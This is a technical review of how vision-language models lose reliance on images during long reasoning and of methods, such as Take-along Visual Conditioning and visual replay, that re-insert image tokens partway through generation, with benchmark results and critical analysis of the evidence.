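# Re-injecting visual evidence partway through long multimodal generations

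## How a model holds an image while it writes, and how reliance on it falls

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. Most current ones join an image encoder to a large language model. The encoder runs once, before the answer begins, and the language model then writes the answer token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). Answers that require step-by-step reasoning can run to thousands of tokens, and the text tends to depend less on the image as it gets longer. Re-injection methods try to counter this by feeding image features to the model again after generation has begun. Whether this helps depends on why the dependence falls, which is less settled than the literature's usual term, "visual forgetting", suggests.

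### From pixels to the KV cache

A user gives a model a photograph of a kitchen and asks, "How many cups are on the table?" The model's image encoder cuts the photograph into small square patches and computes a vector for each. A projector, in the simplest case a single linear map, converts these vectors into the format the language model uses for words. The converted vectors are called image tokens. Some models combine several patches into one token. Qwen3-VL, a family of open models from Alibaba, merges each two-by-two block. The image tokens go before the question in the prompt, and the language model processes a single sequence containing hundreds or thousands of image tokens, the question, and whatever it has written so far.

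The language model is a stack of layers, 36 of them in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL. At each position in the sequence, a vector called the hidden state passes through these layers. Each layer adds to it twice, first in an attention step that brings in information from other positions, then in a feed-forward step that processes each position separately. Because the layers add to the hidden state rather than overwrite it, engineers call the running sum the residual stream. Feature injection, one of the two routes for re-injection, adds image features to hidden states at a chosen layer.

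In the attention step each position has a query, a key and a value, all vectors. The model compares the query at position *t* with the key at position *k* to get a score *s*, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into weights:

$$a_{t,k} = \frac{e^{s_{t,k}}}{\sum_{j \le t} e^{s_{t,j}}}$$

The weights are positive and sum to one, so more weight on one token leaves less for the others. Position *t* then receives the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. Every layer does this several times in parallel, in units called heads.

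The sum in the denominator stops at *t* because the causal mask prevents each position from attending to later ones. The image tokens come before the question, so they cannot attend to it, and the model computes the same hidden states for the kitchen image whether the question is about the cups or the clock. The question tokens and every answer token can attend to the image.

Since nothing later can change an earlier position, the model stores each position's keys and values once, in the KV cache, and reuses them. The same image tokens are therefore available at the two-thousandth word of an answer as at the first, but how much attention the model gives them can change.

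A minority of models keep the image features outside the text sequence. DeepMind's Flamingo (2022), for example, added cross-attention layers in which text positions query those features directly. The softmax in these layers runs over image features alone, so a longer text does not take attention weight away from them. Research on visual forgetting mostly concerns models that put image and text in a single sequence.

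### Attention share and visual reliance

An easy way to follow the image's role is to add up the weight on its tokens. Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LOOKBACK*, a method for choosing the best of several candidate answers, define a "visual lookback score" that does this for each generated token *t*, averaging over all *L* layers and *H* heads:

$$A_t = \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\;\sum_{k \,\in\, \text{image}} a_{t,k}^{(\ell,h)}$$

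This is one version of the attention share. Others use a single layer, or only the last few.

The image's share of attention falls partly because the text keeps growing. *Persistent Visual Memory* (2026) splits the softmax denominator into a part from the image tokens, whose number is fixed, and a part from the text, which gains a term with every token. If all tokens had equal scores, 1,000 image tokens would receive 91% of the attention alongside 100 text tokens and 20% alongside 4,000. Real scores are far from equal, and *Direct Visual Grounding by Directing Attention of Visual Tokens* (2025) reports that answer tokens give the image only a small fraction of their attention. *RAVE* (2026) still found a decline in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-4B, where attention moved from the image to the model's own answer as the answer grew.

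Attention share also depends on what kind of word comes next. Cho and colleagues found above-average scores for nouns, adjectives and numerals, and below-average scores for determiners, auxiliaries and conjunctions. A passage with many function words could therefore lower the average even if nothing has gone wrong. Cho and colleagues also note that high visual attention does not guarantee a correct answer.

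Visual reliance, a different quantity, is how much the output would change if someone removed or altered the image. *From Table to Cell* (Kwok, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a table-reasoning system called TABALIGN, gives a striking example of the gap between the two. The researchers showed Qwen3-VL-8B 180 tables as pictures and recorded the attention of the last prompt token, the position from which the model produces the first word of its answer. Each prompt held between 392 and 1,292 image tokens, which received zero attention in the last four layers. In a check of 30 examples, 4.9% of the attention went to the question, 6.6% to the word "Answer:" and the rest to system text and formatting. For those 30 examples, the researchers also recorded all 36 layers, and the image tokens received zero attention in every one.

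Kwok and colleagues conclude that the visual content had already passed into the hidden states of text tokens, and that the last position picks it up from there, so a low attention share for the picture does not mean the model ignores it. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) provide good independent support for such a relay in *Do VLMs Need to Keep Looking at Long Videos While They Reason?* They blocked the question tokens from attending to a video while the model processed the prompt, and accuracy on immediate answers fell to the level of a model with no video. Most of what the answer took from the video had therefore come through the question tokens.

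The exact zero is somewhat suspect, though. A softmax weight is never truly zero, and Kwok and colleagues ran the model in a compressed 4-bit format. They summed the weights at high precision, but that cannot restore values that an earlier step had rounded away or masked out. The result also fits poorly with *RAVE*, where a smaller model of the same family starts well above zero. And because the measurement came without a score for the answers to those prompts, it does not show on its own that the model was using the tables. In *VLMs Read Aloud*, Shi (2026) cut attention from question and answer tokens to an image of text, one layer at a time, and located the reading in layers 14 to 30 of Qwen3-VL-8B. So the image does reach the answer through attention in this model, at least if one counts attention from the question tokens, which a measurement at the last position alone can miss.

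In *ReMAP*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured reliance directly. They had a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B reason through 697 visual questions, then ran the same text through the model again with the image patches shuffled and counted how often the most likely next token changed. It changed at 11.73% of positions in the first eighth of the reasoning and at 2.25% in the last eighth. With blank images, the decline was nearly the same, from 14.82% to 2.50%. So reliance does fall, and the evidence no longer depends on attention maps. But the second run kept all the earlier text, including anything the model had already written about the image.

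### The benchmarks

Papers in this field often use four tests. CHAIR checks captions for objects that are not in the picture. CHAIR-I is the share of mentioned objects that are absent, and CHAIR-S is the share of captions that mention at least one absent object. Lower is better on both, but CHAIR does not penalize omissions, so a caption that mentions few objects can score well. POPE asks yes/no questions about whether a given object is in the image. HallusionBench also asks yes/no questions, about images such as charts, maps and optical illusions. It often uses an original and an edited version of an image, so that a model answering from general knowledge gets one of the pair wrong. MathVista has 6,141 problems that combine mathematics with figures, charts and photographs, though many papers report only its 1,000-problem "testmini" subset.

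A gain on POPE, a popular benchmark, is weak evidence that a model relies more on the image. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) tested seven models on POPE and two other question-answering sets. Accuracy dropped to near chance with no image, but most models stayed well above chance with a black or heavily blurred one.

### Removing the image halfway

*Mitigating Visual Forgetting via Take-along Visual Conditioning for Multi-modal Long CoT Reasoning* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment that did most to establish visual forgetting, and goes on to propose re-presenting the image during reasoning. Sun and colleagues tested QVQ-72B-Preview, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, on MathVista. They excluded the 30.9% of problems that the model could answer from the question text alone, because removing the image from those problems would not test whether the model relies on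 it.

For the rest, they let the model reason normally and divided each chain of reasoning into eight equal parts by token count. They then cut the chain at one of eight points, the earliest before any reasoning, and kept the text up to the cut. They cleared the KV cache and had the model finish from only the question and the kept text, with no image. Clearing the cache makes the test strict, because the model computed the stored keys and values of the earlier words while the image was visible, and these could have carried visual information forward.

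Accuracy was 43.1 with the image present throughout. Removing the image halfway lowered it by 2.2 points, to 40.9, and removing it early lowered it by about 20 points. Sun and colleagues describe the loss as shrinking roughly exponentially the later the image is removed. They found a matching decline in attention, with the image largely gone from the attention maps after about 20% of the tokens.

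### Forgotten, or already written down

Sun and colleagues interpret the small late loss as a defect. They argue that the model stops using the image and relies too heavily on its own text, so an early misreading goes uncorrected and later steps build on it. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) interprets a similar fall in attention the same way, and *Remember-R1* (2026) describes reasoning that drifts from the visual facts as the chain gets longer.

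The same results could also occur if the model no longer needs the image because it has already written down the relevant details, just as a person can put away a geometry diagram after copying the side lengths. In that case, removing the image halfway through the reasoning should do little harm, and a loss of 2.2 points is what one would expect if the model had left out a few details. Neither the removal experiment nor the shuffled-image test of Jiang and colleagues can distinguish this more benign explanation from the other, because under both the later text has stopped depending on the image.

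Li and colleagues come closest to separating the two, although they worked with video. They asked Qwen3.6-27B questions about lectures (the VideoMMMU benchmark) and short films (Video-Holmes), and hid the video from attention after the model had written a set number of tokens. Its answers averaged a little over 3,000 tokens. The table shows the change in accuracy compared with keeping the video visible throughout.

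| Video hidden | Lectures (points) | Short films (points) |
|---|---|---|
| from the start | −16.8 | −6.1 |
| after 64 tokens | −14.3 | −4.6 |
| after 128 tokens | −10.0 | −3.3 |
| after 256 tokens | −5.0 | −3.4 |
| after 512 tokens | 0.0 | +0.4 |

This is the same curve that Sun and colleagues found, with the loss disappearing after about a sixth of the answer. Li and colleagues then asked the model to begin by writing timestamped notes on what the question required, and hid the video when the notes were done. The notes took a median of 169 to 200 tokens, and accuracy came within 2.5 points of full-video reasoning on lectures and 0.5 on films. Leaving the video visible after the notes did not significantly improve accuracy. When they swapped in notes on another video, accuracy fell by 22.2 points on lectures and 17.0 on films, further than when the model had neither notes nor video, so the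 model was answering from the notes.

Their attention figures also suggest that the model had finished using the video once it had written its notes. Attention to the video, which was still visible, fell by 66% after the notes, compared with 43% at the same point in ordinary reasoning. There was little sign that this steeper drop harmed accuracy.

Shi found that models take notes on an image without being asked. When Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking answered questions about passages of text shown as images, its reasoning repeated at least six consecutive words from its own transcript of the passage in 88% of cases. Models without a reasoning phase scored 7 to 14 points lower when they answered from the image than when they answered from their own transcript of it. Writing the evidence down accounted for much of the thinking model's smaller gap, which was 6.0 points and rose to 13.1 when Shi suppressed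 the reasoning.

For lectures, films and printed text, the note-taking account looks stronger, but it is harder to extend to evidence that is difficult to put into words. In Shi's experiments, when the relevant part of a document was purely pictorial, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 8.3 points lower answering from its own transcript than from the page. Li and colleagues used only multiple-choice questions, and they acknowledge that open-ended tasks with fine spatial detail may benefit from keeping some of the video in view. A geometry figure, the typical MathVista case, falls somewhere in between, because "AB = 5" is easy to write down but the exact way six lines cross is hard to describe.

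Re-injection can therefore help only when the model never wrote down the evidence it needs, perhaps because the need became clear only later, or when it wrote the evidence down wrongly. If the text already records the evidence correctly, a second look can only repeat it. Wrong notes are the harder case because the model must favor the image over its own text. *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong* (2026) suggests that many models do not. Swapping the image while keeping a model's written rationale fixed moved results by only 2.0 to 8.9 points across seven models. In a related test, however, three frontier systems, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, did favor the image.

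However, re-injection could gain more than the 2.2 points reported by Sun and colleagues, which measure what the image was still contributing in the second half of the reasoning. QVQ got more than half of the retained problems wrong even with the image available throughout, and some of those failures may well have begun with a misread figure.

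## Why a second copy of the image can help while the first is still available

A second copy of an image contains no visual information that the first lacked. The image encoder turns the same pixels into the same tokens every time, and the original tokens stay in the KV cache for the whole answer. If the second copy helps, the cause must lie in what the language model does with the extra tokens.

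### What an exact copy does

Suppose first that the copy has exactly the same keys and values as the original at every layer. For one attention head, let *V* be the sum of $e^{s}$ over the image tokens and *T* the same sum over all the other tokens. The image's share of attention is *V*/(*V* + *T*). With a second copy it becomes

$$\frac{2V}{2V+T} = \frac{e^{\ln 2}\,V}{e^{\ln 2}\,V+T}$$

The right-hand side is the share a single copy of the image would get if ln 2, about 0.69, were added to the score of each image token. The head's output is also the same, because both copies carry the same values and the output depends only on their combined weight. By the same argument, *n* copies have the same effect as adding ln *n* to each image token's score. *Prune-and-Merge* (2026), which speeds up image encoders by merging similar tokens, applies the rule in reverse. It adds log *s* to the score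 of a token that stands for *s* patches, which gives the token the influence of *s* identical copies.

Suppose an image takes up 576 tokens, as in the open model LLaVA-1.5, and every token has the same attention score. The image receives 85% of the attention when there are 100 text tokens, but only 12.6% when there are 4,000. Adding a second copy of the image raises that 12.6% to 22.4%, and getting back to 85% would take 40 copies in total.

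Real attention scores are not equal, but a second copy still raises a head's image share from *p* to 2*p*/(1 + *p*), which nearly doubles a small share and barely changes a large one. *IKOD* (2025) recorded individual heads in three models and found that attention to the image was strong in middle and deep layers early in the text, but had dropped in at least 91% of heads by the end. *Keep Images in Sight* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) placed about 32,000 tokens of unrelated essays between an image and a question, and the average image share in a LLaVA model fell from 11.08% to 1.51%. For a head with a 1.51% share, a second copy would raise the share to about 3.0%, and returning to 11.08% would take roughly eight copies in total.

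An exact copy also leaves the balance between patches unchanged. If an attention head puts little weight on the corner of the kitchen table where the last cup stands, doubling every patch will not make that corner stand out from the rest of the image. An exact copy would therefore only add a constant to the patches' attention scores, which attention amplification does without extra tokens. But the language model processes a real copy at a new position and after different text, so its keys and values differ from the original's.

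### Nearness

Attention has no built-in sense of order, so models have to add information about position. Most current ones use rotary position encoding, or RoPE, which treats each query and key as a set of number pairs and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. When the model compares a query at position *m* with a key at position *n*, only the difference between the two rotations affects the score:

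$$s_{m,n} = \frac{q^{\top} R(n-m)\, k}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Here *q* and *k* are the vectors before rotation, *d* is the number of entries in each, and *R* is the rotation for the distance between the two tokens. Some pairs rotate a full turn within a few tokens, while others barely rotate over a thousand.

A copy placed just before the next word is much closer to it than the original is, but it is less obvious than many papers assume that closeness raises the attention score. *Mitigating Object Hallucination via Concentric Causal Attention* (2024) linked the long-distance decay of rotary position encoding to hallucinated objects. In *Beyond Sequential Distance*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) cite an upper bound on the size of the score that tends to shrink with distance, and conclude that the encoding mathematically suppresses the image as the answer grows. This conclusion is too strong because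 the bound limits both positive and negative scores, and a strongly negative score that moves toward zero would gain attention weight.

Research on text models gives further reasons for doubt. In *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) found that Gemma 7B uses the slowest-rotating pairs, which distance affects least, far more than the others. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) derives a gradual decay within a layer, but finds that the causal mask counteracts it over many layers by shifting attention toward earlier tokens.

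Xu and colleagues tested the effect of position by taking short inputs, with nothing between the image and the question, and changing only the position numbers, as if thousands of tokens separated the two. With a gap of about 24,000 positions, all four models lost points on TextVQA, a set of questions about writing in photographs. The LLaVA model lost about six points, whether the question moved later or the image keys moved earlier. But the effect was uneven. On POPE, with a gap of about 8,000, InternVL3-2B lost 11.2 points when the question moved and only 0.4 when the keys did.

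Xu and colleagues then ran the reverse test, keeping the essays in place but rotating the cached image keys so that the image counted as adjacent to the question. This improved 97 of 100 scores across ten models and ten benchmarks. On document questions (DocVQA), Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 93.5 without the essays, 52.6 with them, and 76.8 with them after the rotation. The test added no image tokens and did not process the image again, so moving the image's position closer was enough to recover more than half of that loss.

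This is strong evidence that nearness can matter, but it probably overstates how much a copy inserted halfway through an answer gains from being near. Reasoning chains of a few thousand tokens are far shorter than the essays. The rotation also came before the model processed the question, so the question tokens could draw relevant information from the image at close range. Li and colleagues' blocking experiment on video showed that much of the visual information reaches the answer through the question tokens. A copy inserted during the answer comes too late to affect those tokens.

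### What comes before the copy

The causal mask also gives a later copy an advantage because, unlike the original image tokens, the copy can attend to the question, any reasoning written so far and all of the first image. In most of these language models, a patch in the first image can attend only to the patches before it, although the image encoder has already mixed information across the picture.

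Repetition also works for plain text. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) repeats the whole prompt so that every prompt token can attend to every other. With reasoning off, repetition won 47 of 70 comparisons and lost none. *Seeing is Understanding* (2025) changes the attention mask so that image tokens can attend to the question after them, which gives them similar access without a second copy.

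In *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026) measured how much a question changes the image's hidden states in Qwen3-VL-8B. They compared these states with those of the image shown alone, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way. When the question came after the image, the similarity averaged 0.91, and the system prompt at the start accounts for the difference from 1. When the question came first, the average was 0.86, and the similarity was as low as 0.62 for the most affected patches.

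Yet putting the question first made the answers worse. On NaturalBench, where a group of related questions counts only if the model gets all of them right, accuracy was 27.0% with the question first and 35.1% with the question last. Repeating the image after the question raised the 27.0% only to about 28%. Abhinandan and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to the model attending little, at the end of the prompt, to a question that came hundreds of image tokens earlier. Repeating both, in the order image, question, image, question, gave 37.4%.

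A copy of the image that depends on the question helps only if the model can still use the question. The same may apply to the model's latest reasoning when an image is inserted during an answer, since the image puts a large block of tokens between that reasoning and what the model writes next.

### Repeating the image before the answer

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Replay Before You Reply*, studied in more detail what a second copy of the image does. They inserted the copy before generation started, so their experiments test the mechanism but not its use partway through an answer. They tested nine open models from three families, and GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, on seven reasoning and five perception benchmarks. Repeating the image–question pair raised each of the twelve models' overall average by 0.1 to 1.7 points.

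They also compared different orders for the open models. The table gives the average change in points relative to a single image followed by a single question.

| Order | Qwen2.5-VL | Gemma 3 | MiniCPM 4.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image, image, question | +0.4 | +0.2 | +0.5 | +0.4 |
| Image, question, question | +0.1 | +0.5 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Image, question, image | +0.8 | +0.3 | +0.4 | +0.5 |
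| Image, question, image, question | +0.9 | +0.8 | +0.7 | +0.8 |

The first and third rows use the same content, but only in the third can the second image attend to the question. That order did better in two families and slightly worse in MiniCPM. Its average advantage of 0.1 points is too small to establish much, because Zhang and colleagues estimate the sampling error of a single model's average at about 0.5 points. The comparison also puts the late copy at somewhat of a disadvantage, because it moves the question further from the answer, as did the arrangement that hurt performance in tests by Abhinandan and colleagues.

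A better control repeats the question as well. Three models scored 0.31, 0.46 and 1.15 points higher when the prompt was ordered image, question, image, question than when both images came before both questions, although the two prompts had the same length. On LogicVista, a set of visual logic problems, Zhang and colleagues kept the repeated pair but stopped the second image from attending to the first image and the question. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-32B fell from 59.28% to 55.93%, slightly below the 56.82% it reached with only the question repeated. The drop amounts to 15 answers out of 447, and blocking attention can disturb a model in other ways, but both controls suggest that it matters what the second image can attend to.

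#### Where the second image attends

Zhang and colleagues mapped attention from the second image to the first in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, comparing a second copy placed after the question with one placed before it. When the question was about the color of a soccer player's bib, the later copy attended more to that player and less to the kicker and the ball. In two diagrams, attention to the region relevant to the question increased similarly. This increase appeared in every layer from 14 to 27 in all three examples, but results in earlier layers were mixed. An exact copy could not redirect attention this way, because it treats all patches alike. However, these are only three examples, and the maps do not establish that the shift improved the answers.

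#### What the second image's hidden states hold

Zhang and colleagues tested what information the added tokens carry. They gave six models an image, a question, an added block of tokens and the word "Answer:", which could attend only to the block and itself. Any information about the image or the question therefore had to come through the block. When the block was a copy of the image, the models recovered 81% to 103% of the accuracy gain that the full prompt gave over a baseline of "Answer:" alone.

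More surprisingly, adding a plain white image to MiniCPM-o 4.5 produced a gain of 35.8 points, compared with 34.5 for a real copy. The gains largely vanished when the researchers stopped the added block from attending to the earlier prompt, so the white image's hidden states had picked up information from the first image and the question. Zhang and colleagues describe the added tokens as a scratchpad. White images barely helped Qwen2.5-VL, perhaps because its encoder turns a uniform picture into identical tokens, but images of random noise did help.

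Some of this carries over to ordinary answers. The researchers compared two copies of the question with and without a white image between them. Adding the white image raised reasoning scores by 1.6 points in MiniCPM-o 4.5 and 0.9 in Gemma-3-12B, but by only 0.1 in Qwen2.5-VL-32B. The white image scored 1.1 points higher than a second copy of the real image in MiniCPM-o, but 1.9 points lower in Qwen2.5-VL-32B. Some models benefit from the extra room for computation, so a gain from a second image doesn't prove that the model looked at the picture again. Any test of re-injection needs a blank or noise image as a control.

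Extra attention weight explains little of the gain in these experiments. If it were the main cause, shrinking the second image to a quarter of its tokens should have removed much of the benefit, because a quarter-size copy with similar scores adds only about ln 1.25 (0.22) instead of ln 2 (0.69). But accuracy was slightly higher than with a full-size copy, rising from 69.75% to 69.95% in Qwen2.5-VL-32B and from 62.55% to 62.98% in Qwen3.8-27B. Shifting the second image by a few pixels also improved results on reasoning tasks by an average of 0.3 to 1.3 points in three models.

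#### Whether written reasoning can replace it

Repeating the image and question raised Qwen2.5-VL-32B's score by 1.3 points without step-by-step reasoning and by 1.4 with it. Reasoning did not reduce the gain, even though a model that reasons can attend to both the image and the question as it writes. For text, reasoning seems to make repetition largely unnecessary. Repeating the question raised the average score of Qwen2.5-32B, a text-only model, by 3.1 points when it had to answer at once, but by only 0.7 when it could reason first.

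Zhang and colleagues explain that generated text can add new states but cannot revise the image's existing ones. Their tests of Qwen3.8-27B at least partly support this explanation. The gain was 2.9 points at the highest reasoning setting, where answers averaged over 4,000 tokens, and 2.2 to 2.7 points at the other three settings. But BabyVision, one of the five benchmarks, accounted for 46% to 64% of the gain in the three modes with explicit thinking, so the benefit for long reasoning may be concentrated in certain kinds of task.

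A second copy of the image can also lower scores. On RefCOCOg, which tests whether a model can draw a box around a described object, accuracy fell by an average of 1.1 points in the six models that could do the task. A version of LLaVA-OneVision-7B trained only on single images scored 0.8 points lower across the 12 benchmarks when the image–question pair was repeated. After further training on repeated pairs, it scored 49.66, compared with 49.01 for a version given the same amount of training on ordinary prompts. Some models may therefore need training to use a second copy, which matters for methods that insert one at a point in the sequence where the model was never trained to expect an image.

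In all these prompts, the first image was only a question's length away, so the second copy gained little from being closer. During a long answer, being closer could help more, and the copy's hidden states could also depend on the reasoning so far. Attention after a mid-answer copy has to be measured separately, though, as it was for ReGround, a method covered later. Access to the reasoning could direct the model to a detail in the second copy that became important only at that point. It could also carry an error forward, because a model that has already written that there are three cups will process the second image with that count in its context.

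## Putting the image back into the context during long reasoning

Removing the image halfway through the reasoning hurt performance only slightly, which Sun and colleagues took as a sign that the model made too little use of the image in the second half. To correct this, they built Take-along Visual Conditioning (TVC), which gives the model the image tokens again partway through its reasoning, on a fixed schedule, along with a bridging sentence such as "Let me see the image again." Ordinary models are not used to receiving an image in the middle of their own reasoning, so TVC also includes a training stage.

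### Training on edited reasoning

The training data came from a teacher model, QVQ-72B-Preview, which Sun and colleagues had also used for the removal experiment. QVQ worked through problems from public datasets, most of them mathematical, and got 55.8% wrong on the first attempt. It then tried each failed problem eight more times, with some randomness, and the researchers kept the shortest correct attempt, if any. They limited the chains to between 200 and 8,000 tokens and threw out those with more than 25 words like "Wait" and "Alternatively", which tended to go in circles. They report about 200,000 chains, although their breakdown by source adds up to 341,000.

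QVQ doesn't return to the image while reasoning, so the researchers edited the chains to include the image a second time. Their general method allows several insertions at points of self-reflection, but the first implementation makes only one, at the midpoint. There they inserted the image tokens and the bridging sentence, and had the model write a new caption of the image. They then fine-tuned the 7-billion and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2-VL on the edited chains, updating the language model and the projector but not the image encoder. Training took ten hours on 64 GPUs for the smaller model and about four days for the larger one.

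The caption makes the results harder to interpret. It describes the image again, so the student also learns to write a new description halfway through its reasoning. Any benefit from that description would count as a benefit of TVC, even if the extra image tokens helped little.

### Shrinking the image and clearing the cache

At inference, TVC first average-pools the image tokens, replacing each square block of neighboring tokens with their mean. It then clears the KV cache and has the model process the question, the reasoning so far, the bridging sentence and the pooled tokens before the model resumes reasoning.

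Pooling greatly reduces the number of image tokens. Qwen2-VL makes one token from each square of 28 by 28 pixels, so a picture of 1,120 by 896 pixels becomes a 40-by-32 grid of 1,280 tokens. The table shows the effect of pooling on that picture, alongside the average accuracy that Sun and colleagues measured for the 7B model on three mathematics benchmarks.

| Pooling | Tokens in the second copy | Pixels per token | Average accuracy |
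|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,280 | 28 × 28 | 43.1 |
| 2 × 2 | 320 | 56 × 56 | 43.0 |
| 4 × 4 | 80 | 112 × 112 | 43.2 |

After clearing the cache, the model must recompute the keys and values of everything it has written. It can do this in one parallel pass, which is much faster than generating the text was, but adding the new tokens at the end would avoid the work altogether. A reset is necessary only if something earlier in the sequence changes. Sun and colleagues describe the step both as reintroducing the image and as shifting it to a later stage, so it is unclear whether the original image tokens stay in the context. If they do, the model has 1,360 image tokens to attend to after the image is reintroduced; otherwise it has only the 80 pooled tokens, and the rest of the answer takes less compute than it would have without TVC.

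It's surprising that such heavy pooling does no harm. After 4 × 4 pooling, one vector represents an area of 112 by 112 pixels, which in a geometry figure could hold a side-length label and the corner next to it. The extra attention weight is also tiny. If the original image stays and the pooled tokens get similar scores, adding a copy one-sixteenth the size raises the image's attention share only as much as adding ln(17/16), or about 0.06, to the original tokens' scores would. Perhaps a rough copy is enough to direct the model's attention back to the original. Or perhaps the added tokens mostly allow more computation, like the white images that Zhang and colleagues inserted. Sun and colleagues did not try a blank image, so their experiments can't distinguish between these possibilities.

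### Results on five mathematics benchmarks

Sun and colleagues tested TVC on MathVista and four other benchmarks. MathVision contains competition problems, MathVerse tests whether models read the diagrams in visual problems, DynaMath tests how robust their mathematical reasoning is, and OlympiadBench contains olympiad problems in mathematics and physics.

| Model | Average | MathVista | MathVision | MathVerse | DynaMath | OlympiadBench |
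|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 23.2 | 60.9 | 16.3 | 24.6 | 11.0 | 3.2 |
| TVC-7B | 30.9 | 68.1 | 22.7 | 38.9 | 15.1 | 9.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 32.6 | 69.7 | 26.6 | 36.2 | 20.0 | 10.3 |
| QVQ-72B-Preview | 40.0 | 71.4 | 35.9 | 41.5 | 30.7 | 20.4 |
| TVC-72B | 43.4 | 72.2 | 41.9 | 48.8 | 30.0 | 24.3 |

TVC-72B's average score was 3.4 points higher than that of QVQ, its teacher and the previous best model. Most of the advantage came from MathVerse (7.3 points) and MathVision (6.0). TVC-72B led by only 0.8 points on MathVista and did slightly worse than QVQ on DynaMath.

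The filtering, rather than the second look, could explain at least part of the student's lead over its teacher. QVQ's benchmark score includes all its mistakes, whereas the student learned only from chains that reached the right answer, including those QVQ found on a retry. A student trained on a model's correct answers can outscore that model without any change in how it handles images. Sun and colleagues did not report a 72B student trained on the same chains without the second look, so we can't tell how much of the 3.4 points comes from the second look.

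### How much the second image contributes

They did run that comparison for the 7B model, on three of the benchmarks.

| 7B model | MathVista | MathVision | MathVerse | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 60.9 | 16.3 | 24.6 | 33.9 |
| Fine-tuned on ordinary chains | 63.5 | 19.8 | 31.6 | 38.3 |
| Ordinary chains, second image at inference | 66.2 | 22.3 | 34.7 | 41.0 |
| Edited chains, no second image at inference | 66.7 | 21.8 | 35.6 | 41.4 |
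| Edited chains and second image (full TVC) | 68.1 | 22.7 | 38.9 | 43.2 |

Full TVC gained 9.3 points over the untouched model. Ordinary fine-tuning on the distilled chains accounts for 4.4 of those points, nearly half. Re-presenting the image at inference added 2.7 points to the model trained on ordinary chains and 1.8 to the one trained on edited chains, about 29% and 19% of the total gain.

These gains are modest but probably real, since scores rose on all three benchmarks in both comparisons. The second image helped a model that had never trained on one, so the need for special training that Zhang and colleagues observed in a version of LLaVA-OneVision evidently does not apply to every model.

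The fourth row is harder to explain. Training on edited chains added 3.1 points even when the model received the image only once at inference. Sun and colleagues suggest that the model implicitly learned to use visual information more. The new captions alone might have produced the gain by teaching the model to describe the picture again midway through its reasoning. A run with the captions but no inserted image tokens would have tested this.

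A later paper, *Remember-R1*, lists TVC-7B at 62.1 on MathVista, six points below the original result, without explaining how it obtained the number. Leaving out the second image during evaluation could account for some of the difference, but Sun and colleagues got 66.7 without it. At 62.1, TVC would be only 1.2 points above the model it started from. The *Remember-R1* table also gives TVC-7B 22.7 on MathVision, matching the original paper, so the discrepancy may come from how the two groups ran or scored MathVista.

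Sun and colleagues mention two limits of their method. Returning to the image more often doesn't help with problems beyond the model's reasoning ability, and the delay makes the method a poor fit for tasks such as robot navigation.

### Replaying the image without training

TVC always inserts the image and the bridging sentence together, so its ablations don't show which of them helps. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (September 2025) compares the two on three 7B reasoning models (R1-OneVision, VLAA-Thinker and Vision-R1) and four benchmarks (MathVerse, LogicVista, HallusionBench and MMStar, a general set whose questions require the image).

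The researchers first interrupted the models at various points and made them answer immediately. Accuracy rose early in the reasoning, then leveled off or fell. On MMStar and HallusionBench, it ended more than two points below its peak. GPT-5 classified 55% of Vision-R1's failures as misreadings of the image and 33% as faulty logic. Of the problems it ultimately got wrong, Vision-R1 answered 4.5% correctly when stopped 20% of the way through its reasoning and 8.8% when stopped at 60%. Lucky guesses probably inflate these figures, since many of the questions are multiple-choice or yes/no.

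They then tried two remedies during the reasoning, without further training. "Visual replay" inserted a lower-resolution copy of the image at four roughly evenly spaced points, each at a comma, period or line break to avoid splitting a phrase. The "focus prompt" inserted only a sentence, such as "I need to see the image" or "I have to look back", at about the same places. On average, visual replay scored about 1.5 points higher than ordinary reasoning, and the focus prompt helped less. The table gives scores for two of the models.

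| Model and benchmark | Ordinary reasoning | Sentence | Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLAA-Thinker, MathVerse | 48.2 | 48.8 | 49.8 |
| VLAA-Thinker, LogicVista | 48.5 | 49.2 | 49.9 |
| VLAA-Thinker, MMStar | 49.7 | 51.1 | 52.9 |
| VLAA-Thinker, HallusionBench | 54.7 | 55.2 | 56.2 |
| Vision-R1, MathVerse | 52.4 | 52.8 | 53.4 |
| Vision-R1, LogicVista | 49.7 | 50.2 | 50.7 |
| Vision-R1, MMStar | 61.4 | 61.8 | 62.1 |
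| Vision-R1, HallusionBench | 49.5 | 50.5 | 51.8 |

The image scored higher than the sentence in every row, but the sentence, which adds no visual tokens, still produced a little over 40% of the image's gain. On a wider set of ten benchmarks, VLAA-Thinker averaged 51.7 with ordinary reasoning, 52.3 with the sentence and 53.2 with the image. Some of TVC's gain at inference may therefore come from its bridging sentence, which is only a handful of tokens long.

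The comparison is imperfect because the two remedies also differed in form. The image came in a new user message, while the sentence appeared in the model's own answer as if the model had written it. A new user message might prompt a model to check its work whatever the message contains. As with TVC, a blank image in the same position would have been a useful control.

The researchers also plotted Vision-R1's attention on one MathVerse problem. The image's share jumped after each insertion, whether of replayed image tokens or the sentence. Some of the jump after replay is automatic, because replay adds image tokens and the measure counts all earlier ones. The jump after the sentence is more informative, because the number of image tokens stayed the same.

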